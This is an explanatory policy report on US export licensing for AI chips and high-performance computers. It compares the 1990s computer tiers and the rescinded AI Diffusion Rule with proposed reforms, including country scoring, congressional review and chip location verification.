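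The boundaries between tiers created problems too. Hong Kong stayed in tier 2 after its return to China in 1997. A buyer there could get a 9,000-MTOPS computer without a licence, while a civilian buyer across the border in Shenzhen needed one for anything above 7,000 MTOPS. Hong Kong bought 82 high-performance computers in fiscal 1996 and 1997, slightly more than mainland China. GAO thought the difference in tiers made shipments to Hong Kong important to monitor, though the purchases could reflect ordinary business demand.

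Computers shipped to a tier 1 country without a licence could also be re-exported from there. Foreign officials told GAO that they didn't enforce US limits on re-exporting such machines. GAO could not establish whether any had been re-exported improperly.

### Upgrades, clusters and rising thresholds

A buyer who wanted more speed than the limit allowed had two options. One was to buy a computer below the limit and add processors later, in some cases without the seller's knowledge. The other was to connect many small computers into a cluster. On paper, this took very few:

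7,000 MTOPS ÷ 408 MTOPS per desktop ≈ 17.2

Eighteen desktop computers, none of which needed a licence for China, therefore together exceeded the limit for Chinese civilian users. A real cluster would have been slower than its combined MTOPS rating, which measures theoretical speed and excludes the time computers spend exchanging data.

There is less evidence that buyers used these methods. US agencies gave GAO no proof that any country of concern had illegally upgraded an American machine past the limit. Exporters also sold only 268 machines of 5,000 to 7,000 MTOPS, compared with 1,060 of 3,000 to 5,000. One might expect a cluster of sales just below 7,000 if buyers had been choosing computers to stay under the limit. This is a weak test, since 72 per cent of all the machines went to tier 1 countries, which had no limit to avoid.

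GAO's *Export Controls* (December 2000) called the whole system ineffective because controls on individual machines could not stop countries from clustering slower ones. GAO also called MTOPS an outdated and invalid measure. The November 2026 rule handles clustering better, at least for rented AI chips, because it adds up the computing power of linked data centres.

Meanwhile, presidents kept raising the thresholds. In January 2002 the limit for countries such as China, India and Russia rose from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). That was 27 times the 1996 limit for civilian users in tier 3, so the limit had doubled about every 15 months. Officials still used discretion, but more in setting thresholds than in judging individual buyers.

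The law required the president to justify these increases to Congress, and GAO repeatedly found the justifications inadequate:

- *July 1999.* The administration argued that faster computers had become "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but no law or regulation defined either term. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) concluded that the president's report did not fully meet the legal requirements.
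- *January 2001.* The president's report acknowledged clustering but did not address all the military uses of computers at the new thresholds, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2001).
- *January 2002.* The increase relied on a forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be widely available. Only one of ten companies that GAO surveyed had such a system, IT World Canada reported.

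In 2002 GAO also objected that the higher limit would let countries of concern buy computers they had struggled to build themselves, so the controls evidently still had some effect despite clustering. GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring a full justification before any further change. Congress did not act, and in 2006 GAO found the next justification incomplete too.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule would have worked

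BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied quotas as well as tiers. It required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world, then made exceptions that depended on the buyer's country:

| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence for companies based there, if the buyer certified that it would follow certain rules |
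| Middle | All other countries, including Poland, India, Israel and the UAE | Small orders exempt; presumption of approval up to a country allocation, denial beyond it |
| Bottom | Macau and D:5 countries, including China | Presumption of denial, as before |

Each country in the middle group had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. In chips, that is:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

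790,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 21,900 B200s

Every country in the group had the same allocation, whatever its size. Malta could have imported about one H100 for every 11 people, and India about one for every 29,000. A government could double its country's allocation by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said these arrangements would also cover clean energy, which has little to do with whether chips reach China.

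When a country has a fixed allocation, the outcome depends on who applies first. BIS planned to count each licence against the country's total, so two identical applications from Thailand could have had opposite results if the allocation ran out between them. BIS also planned to publish running totals, which would have let the second company see that the allocation was running out. It required a purchase order with each application, presumably so that companies couldn't reserve part of an allocation they didn't need.

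Small orders did not count towards the allocation. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or 1,700 H100s. BIS had anticipated some of the obvious ways to abuse this:

- the limit covered a buyer's purchases from all sellers combined;
- the buyer had to certify that it was still below the limit;
- sellers could not use distributors;
- sellers had to report shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

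These safeguards were much weaker against a buyer who set up several companies. Thirty companies that each bought the maximum would have received 807 million TPP in one year, more than a country's three-year allocation. If the companies were new and legally separate, each might have signed the certificate truthfully. The Polish Institute of International Affairs' *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025) raised this problem within days of the rule's publication. A buyer could also have bought 1,700 chips in December and another 1,700 in January, because the limit applied to calendar years.

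Larger buyers could seek validated status for their data centres by meeting security standards and passing a review by several departments. There were two kinds:

- *Universal status* was for companies based in the United States or the top group. It would have let them build in most of the world, but with no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside those countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.
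- *National status* was for companies based anywhere except Macau and D:5 countries. Each could have had the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in a given country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027.

BIS set the limits for national status to lag about a year behind the cluster size it thought developers would need for the most advanced models. By 2027, a single validated company could have had more than six times the standard allocation of the country it operated in. The low country allocation was therefore partly a way to get companies to accept security checks.

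### Objections, and the case for the rule

According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), the middle group included 17 of the 27 EU members. Members of the Parliament objected that this split the EU's single market, in which goods are supposed to move freely. The rule did restrict that movement, since a German company that bought chips under the exception had to certify that it would not pass them to a company in Poland, or to a Polish company's subsidiary in Germany, without permission from BIS.

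In a *Joint Statement*, the European Commission's Virkkunen and Šefčovič called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (Science|Business, 2025) reported fears that the rule could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers.

The immediate effect on Poland would have been small because it had about 5,000 advanced GPUs, a tenth of its 50,000-chip allocation, according to PISM. The institute was more worried that the allocation would eventually be too small for Polish companies to build leading models. It also found the criteria for the top group unclear and questioned the exclusion of Israel and Switzerland.

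Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach" and complained that officials had drafted the document of more than 200 pages in secret. It also said the rule would control technology already found in gaming PCs. That was an exaggeration, because BIS had extended a licence exception to nearly every country for chips not designed or marketed for data centres. But some AI companies publicly supported the rule, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025).

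When the Biden administration published the rule, a week before leaving office, the White House said that the great majority of orders were small enough to be exempt, and called this an improvement on existing practice. It was an improvement for countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, where even a university had needed a licence for a few chips, but a new restriction for countries such as Poland and Switzerland, where buyers had needed none.

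BIS justified the worldwide licence requirement by citing reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. The routes used in later smuggling cases support this argument. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* added that cloud companies choose sites for cheap power and financial incentives, and that the countries offering these may not be reliable partners.

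### A rule that was never enforced

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reported.

The simpler rule never came. A draft reached other departments in February 2026, and it had tiers too, but based on the size of the order:

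| Order | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 GB300s | Accelerated approval |
| Medium-sized installations | Permission to apply, disclosure of the business and its use of the chips, on-site inspections |
| 200,000 GB300s or more for one organisation in one country | Agreement between governments, and investment in US AI infrastructure |

Commerce withdrew the draft in March, according to *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* in Tom's Hardware. In July, Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement.

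Meanwhile the AI Diffusion Rule was still law. In May 2026 GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. Commerce argued that it had only described how it would use its discretion, as a first step towards repealing the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO replied that Commerce was treating the whole rule as already repealed.

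BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight, this also removed the exception for small orders and the validated data centre programme. A university in Singapore would have needed no licence for 1,000 H100s under the AI Diffusion Rule, but it needs one now. The Vanguard USA reported that the rescinding rule says the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The quotas never were, but BIS had relied on the worldwide licence requirement for the UAE that July.

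### Where the discretion went

Fixed rules leave officials less freedom to treat two buyers in the same country differently, but much more depends on how they classify the country. Comparing the two sets of tiers shows how much that can change:

| Country | Computer tier, 1996 | AI chip group, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Switzerland, Mexico | 1 | Middle |
| South Korea | 2 | Top |
| Poland | 2 | Middle |
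| Israel, India | 3 | Middle |

Each change may be justified, since the goods were different and 29 years had passed. But a Swiss buyer could not have worked out from the published criteria why Switzerland had dropped out of the top group. BIS required countries in that group to have measures against diversion and an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use AI in the common interests of the United States and its allies. The ecosystem requirement is at least as open-ended as "overall relations" was in 1996.

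Putting a country in the wrong group also affects every buyer there, whereas a licensing officer's mistake about a Swiss bank affects only that bank. But the classification is public, so the affected countries can object together, as the EU did on the day of the announcement.

Negotiations would have continued under the AI Diffusion Rule too. Governments could have bargained over doubling their allocations, and companies over validated status. BIS and the other departments also planned to review the allocations every year, which would have given countries and companies another chance to lobby each time.

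Because BIS never refused an application under the quotas, nobody knows whether they would have reduced smuggling, or how many buyers would have split their orders. Later approvals do show how tight the quotas would have been. If each chip had only the B200's TPP, the licences compare with a standard country allocation as follows:

| Buyer | Chips approved | Total TPP | Multiple of the country allocation |
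|---|---|---|---|
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | 35,000 | 1.26 billion | 1.6 |
| Firebird, Kazakhstan | 45,000 | 1.62 billion | 2.1 |
| Firebird, Armenia | About 70,000 | 2.52 billion | 3.2 |

Firebird would probably have needed validated status to get this many chips, and Humain would probably have needed either that status or an agreement between the two governments. Competitors could read the security standards for validated status in the regulations, unlike the conditions Humain and Firebird accepted.

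Quotas might also have limited the damage from a buyer that officials had misjudged. If the 136,000 or more GPUs that Megaspeed had imported by November 2025 were H100s, they came to at least 2.7 times a standard country allocation. Purchases made before 2025 would not have counted toward the quota. For the rest, Megaspeed would have had to pass a security review or compete with other buyers for a limited supply, even if officials did not yet suspect it. An honest company of the same size would have faced the same limits.

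## Which reforms would make decisions clearer, and what would they cost?

Most proposals for clearer chip licensing would replace some of the officials' judgement with written rules. Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, set out the general argument in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. A rule takes more work to write, because the government has to decide in advance how to treat every kind of case, including some that never arise. But officials have to work out what a standard means each time they apply it, and people find the result harder to predict. Rules therefore tend to suit decisions that come up often, and standards tend to suit rare or unusual ones.

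For chip licences, detailed criteria are worth writing when:

applications × hours saved on each > extra hours spent writing the criteria

Suppose, to use made-up hours, that the criteria took 10,000 hours to write and saved officials and exporters 20 hours per application. They would save as much time as they took to write after 500 applications. Exporters filed 54 applications for China in a little over five months, or about 120 a year, so criteria for China alone would take about four years to reach that point, by which time the chips would have changed. A single set of criteria covering all countries would reach it sooner. This estimate leaves out the cost of delay, which for a large order is probably far greater than the cost of the paperwork.

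In Kaplow's usual case, a court applies the standard after someone has acted. A licence applicant gets its answer before it ships anything, so vague criteria lead to delays more often than fines. But data-centre operators have to judge for themselves whether a Chinese customer is a "primary user" of their chips, and they find out later whether BIS agrees, so precise wording would help most in their case.

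Published decisions can also turn a standard into something close to a rule, because people learn from precedents. BIS appears to apply a limit of 75,000 chips per supplier and buyer, which is as rigid as a rule but doesn't help companies predict decisions because it is secret.

### Where the bills stand

Three bills were close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). It also reports that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

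| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban the best chips for China; send other proposed licences to Congress | Cleared for the final NDAA |
| Chip Security Act | Require checks on where exported chips are | Cleared for the final NDAA |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China | Cleared for the final NDAA |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Pay people who report smuggling | Passed the Senate in May, then went to the House |
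| RESTRICT Act | Ease transfers to approved US companies abroad | Introduced in the House in December 2025 |

The three bills reached the package through negotiation. MeriTalk reported in *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* that the House passed its defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206 and that the Senate failed to open debate on its own bill. Kasanmascheff (2026) wrote in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House version had no comparable limits on chips.

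Some details were still uncertain because the final text was unpublished. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) reported that in January a House committee approved a ban of at least two years on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. By July the Senate version had cut this to 18 months, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Eastland still gave the figure as at least 18 months in December, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described an updated version with a permanent ban.

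### Published country criteria

BIS could publish the factors it uses to judge a country, how it measures each one, and which scores lead to which treatment. It could also set dates for reviewing the scores, so that governments would know when and how their countries could come off the list of five higher-risk countries. This would address unequal treatment between countries.

Malaysia and Singapore have asked Washington for more clarity, but none of the reporting on the three bills mentions a scoring system. Such a system could build on the November rule, which already names two factors, a country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS, so most of the remaining work is measuring them. BIS could track the share of its inspection requests that a government granted and the number of days it took to answer them. Prosecutions of smugglers should not lower a government's score.

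Suppose that a Malaysian company and a Saudi company each want 5,000 B200s. They have the same security and no Chinese owners or customers. Under the rules of December 2026, their positions are as follows:

| | Malaysia | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Local company | Licence needed, case by case | Licence needed, presumption of approval |
| Stated criteria | The country's export controls and cooperation | None in BIS's summary |
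| American company at the same site | No licence, monthly reports | Licence presumably needed |

The Saudi company has the better chance of approval. The reverse is true for an American company, because the exemption for American buyers is in the part of the rule that covers the five higher-risk countries.

Now suppose that BIS scores both applications out of 100 and approves any that get at least 70. The scores are invented:

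| Criterion | Points available | Malaysian company | Saudi company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site security and an inventory of chips | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Checks on customers and remote users | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement to location checks | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Country: permits for re-exporting chips | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Country: cooperation with inspections | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Country: measured diversion | 10 | 2 | 7 |
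| Total | 100 | 87 | 82 |

Both companies get their chips. If the Malaysian company refused location checks, its score would fall to 67 and BIS would reject its application, but the company would know why and could fix the problem.

The outcome depends heavily on the weights, though. If BIS gave measured diversion 40 points and each of the three company criteria 10, the Malaysian company would score 63 and the Saudi company 73, so only the Saudi one would pass. Even with a published score, officials would still have discretion over the weights, but they would choose one set for all countries, and governments and companies could argue about it in public.

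Governments could also raise their scores without reducing diversion, for example by passing a law they don't enforce. Foreign policy is a lawful ground for a licence decision, but it is hard to score. BIS could let officials depart from the score on foreign policy grounds if they recorded doing so. The main drawback would probably be diplomatic, because a low published score could embarrass a friendly government.

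### Reasons and records

Publishing decisions would help outsiders see whether similar applications get similar answers. BIS released a summary of several years' licences in 2024, so it can apparently publish totals without a change in the law. It could do the same for AI chips every quarter, showing for each country how many applications were approved, denied, returned or pending, how long each took, and which conditions were common.

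Readers could identify some buyers even if BIS withheld their names. For example, few companies could be the Chinese social media firm that was licensed for 150,000 chips. BIS could leave out any category with fewer than, say, five applications. But with only 54 applications spread over several buyers, chips and outcomes, that might remove most of the detail. Publication would work better once applications from Southeast Asia and Brazil have built up.

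Giving written reasons would cost even less, because BIS already has to explain a denial to the applicant, as far as security allows. The gap is in applications returned without action. BIS could mark each one with a standard reason, such as "applicant withdrew" or "documents missing", and publish the totals. People could then tell whether BIS had in effect refused Nvidia's largest requests.

The best argument against giving fuller reasons is that smugglers would learn from them what to hide. A front company that was told it failed because its office was empty could furnish the office and reapply. This matters less when the reason is a volume limit or missing paperwork, because officials lose nothing if the applicant corrects the fault.

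### Review by Congress

The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress regularly see licences for China and other adversaries. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that backs the bill, compared it to the review Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. American Compass and Americans for Responsible Innovation also support it, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. Roll Call reported that Brian Mast, the bill's author, said he had based a revised version partly on technical assistance from the administration.

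Mast offered a detailed version in June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). At least 30 days before approving a licence, BIS would send two congressional committees the application, the buyer's name, the quantity and every condition. It would also certify that:

- the conditions can ensure that the buyer doesn't support an adversary's military, intelligence or surveillance services;
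- the sale won't reduce the supply of chips to US buyers;
- it won't harm the US lead in computing power;
- it won't harm US national security.

BIS would have to attach the analysis behind each certification. That requirement alone could make decisions on Chinese buyers more consistent, because officials would know the committees could compare one decision with another.

The certifications are strict. The first requires BIS to state that the government has no information indicating that the buyer supports such services, even indirectly. The Pentagon's listing of Tencent looks like such information. Under a literal reading, BIS could approve no chips for Tencent but might still approve some for ByteDance, yet in 2026 it approved the same number for both.

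Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution within the 30 days, but that would be very hard because the president can veto the resolution and has up to ten days, not counting Sundays, to decide. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and other countries, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, had the same 30-day wait but no special procedure for blocking a licence. In practice, either version would work mostly through the certifications and the publicity.

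Both texts would also cancel every existing licence to supply advanced chips to companies in China and the other countries of concern, including the approvals for about 880,000 chips. BIS would then have to deny all new applications until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a summary of the July version, mentioned the strategy but not the cancellations or the temporary halt.

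The bill has inconsistencies of its own. It would ban chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, but for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 the limit would be as low as 4,800. A new chip with the same performance as the H200 would therefore be banned, while BIS could still license the H200. The aim is presumably to stop companies from designing new chips for China. The waiting period would also double for applications that BIS sent to Congress between 10 July and 7 September, around the summer recess.

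The bill would do little for fairness between countries, since it covers only China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and any other country under a US arms embargo that the Secretary of State designates. Licences for Saudi Arabia and Malaysia would remain as confidential as they are now. The bill would also add at least a month to each approval, and exporters already complain of long delays.

### Approved buyers and common security standards

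BIS could offer approved-entity lists like the UAE's more widely, but it has not published a security standard that a company could meet to join one.

Mast's amendment goes some way towards fixing this. It would exempt a "trusted United States person" from licences for chips sent outside China and the other D:5 countries, provided that the company kept ownership and control of them. Within 90 days BIS would have to ask for public comment and write standards, including these:

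- physical and online security, and safe repair and disposal of chips;
- thorough checks on customers;
- no more than half of the company's AI computing power outside the United States;
- no more than 10 per cent ownership from countries of concern;
- a yearly audit or signed statement of compliance.

A similar proposal from House Democrats, the *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies Act* (2025), or RESTRICT Act, would speed up transfers to approved US companies abroad.

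Either bill would make the terms more equal among American companies, but local companies would still be excluded. BIS would have to consider extending Mast's scheme to some allies but could decide not to. The amendment uses the list of allies as it stood on 1 January 2026, six months before BIS moved the UAE into A:5, so the UAE apparently wouldn't count as one.

A list open to everyone on the same terms would keep the standards on security and customers but drop the requirement to be American. A Malaysian company that met those standards could then get the same treatment as an American one operating nearby. Such a list would be hard to enforce, because BIS may be able to do little to a foreign company that lies about its chips beyond cutting off future supplies.

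Common standards would also cost small operators more relative to what they spend on chips. If a yearly audit cost $500,000 and a chip cost $40,000, the audit would equal 1.25 per cent of the price of 1,000 chips but 0.025 per cent of the price of 50,000. BIS could reduce the burden by requiring less of small sites.

A standard can only require what operators can prove. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 technical methods by how close they are to use. Cloud companies' billing records are ready now and show who rented how many chips and for how long. Software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who are trying to disguise their work. Meters built into the chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. A standard written in 2027 could therefore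 require customer records but couldn't rely on the chips to report what they were computing.

### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify that exported chips haven't gone to a forbidden destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that supporters in the House described the Chip Security Act as requiring location verification. The committee's looser text would give the Commerce Department a year to choose a method, which could be periodic inspections or inventories instead of signals from the chip. ZDNet Korea noted that the bill did not force companies to install tracking or remote shut-off, and that Commerce could waive some requirements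 if they would hurt US competitiveness. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, made the sensible point in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections give smugglers time to prepare unless they come at short notice.

The most promising method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay gives a maximum distance:

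distance ≤ speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away (the speed of light, 300,000 km/s, × 0.005 s ÷ 2), so it can't be in mainland China. A slow response proves less, because networks add delays and an operator can add more on purpose.

Avellar and Grunewald rated this method highly. They estimated that the software on the chips would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little compared with Nvidia's revenue. The method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it would miss chips diverted on the way to a data centre, though a chip that never reported in would be a warning sign. Someone who took over one of the servers could also fake the measurements.

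Another option is to ask buyers to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within a day or two. Suppose that 5 per cent of a buyer's chips have gone to China. If BIS asks for 60 chips, the chance that at least one is missing is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

The same sample size of 60 chips would be enough for a fleet of any size. In Megaspeed's case, where about 37 per cent of the chips were unaccounted for, a sample of ten would have had a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. BIS would need a register of who owns each chip, which it doesn't have, and embassy staff would have to be able to spot a fake.

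Avellar and Grunewald considered ten methods and gave three the top rating for effectiveness: signal delays, random returns and on-site inspections. The ratings are based on their judgement, not on tests.

Chipmakers have changed their position on tracking. Their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits, Eastland reported. Technical infeasibility is therefore no longer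 a strong objection, at least for Nvidia.

Location checks could do more for consistency than any other proposal here, because they would measure diversion the same way in every country. BIS could then judge Malaysian and Saudi buyers by the share of their chips that were missing, instead of by court cases. But the checks would help little with remote access.

### More staff, inspectors and informants

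Better criteria help little if nobody checks the facts in an application. BIS made 54 pre-licence checks worldwide in fiscal 2025. Checking every AI chip application for China, about 120 a year, would roughly triple that total. Before BIS approved New Matrix and Maginfra, a visit could have revealed their empty offices. More staff would also reduce differences in waiting time between exporters, since those with good connections would gain less from calling an official.

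A bigger budget would take time to help, because new staff would have to learn the work. Avellar and Grunewald suggested that private auditors accredited by BIS could do some of the checking. No accreditation scheme exists yet. Auditors paid by the buyer also have a reason not to find problems, so BIS would have to re-check some audits and ban auditors who had missed problems.

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, from the Republican Mike Rounds and the Democrat Mark Warner, would pay informants instead. Someone whose original information led to a fine would receive 10 to 30 per cent of it, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill could bring in evidence from countries where BIS has no inspectors, but it could also overwhelm a small agency with weak tips that it has to answer on a deadline.

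### Joint rules with other countries

If several countries that make chips or chipmaking machines applied the same criteria, a buyer refused by one couldn't simply turn to another. The MATCH Act aims to do this for the machines. US officials would first negotiate with allies, then impose American controls on the allies' companies if the talks failed. Eastland reported that an earlier draft banned ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced machines, from servicing restricted equipment in China, but that a late change would allow it with US permission. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has good reason to resist.

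The bill would have little effect on whether a company in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur gets its GPUs, since nearly all the best ones are American designs. A shared licensing standard would matter more if other countries' AI chips caught up with American ones. Such a standard would also be slow to change. CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated exports to the Soviet bloc until 1994, required unanimous agreement, so one member could hold up another's sale.

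### The case for keeping discretion

Fixed rules can do lasting damage if they are wrong. In 1998 Congress classed commercial communications satellites as munitions, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. Congress didn't let the president undo most of the change until the defence act for fiscal 2013, whereas BIS can change a licensing policy in weeks. A former congressman who voted for the 1998 change called it a mistake in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) and warned against repeating it with chips.

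He also pointed out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. This means the effect of refusing a sale can change within a year. US controls may not have caused the growth, because China was also telling its companies to buy domestic chips.

Precise limits are also easy to design around. A smuggler who knew the exact criteria for approving a Malaysian buyer could set up a company that met them. Officials who can look at the whole application may notice a problem even when the buyer meets every criterion. They may also have intelligence that they can't put into a public rule.

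These arguments are much stronger for unusual applications than for routine ones. A 5-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi is unusual, has large effects on foreign policy and deserves individual attention. A bank's request for 500 chips is routine, and officials could decide it under a published standard with little risk. They could keep the power to refuse a buyer that met the standard, as long as they recorded the reason. GAO could then count how often they used that power against buyers in each country.
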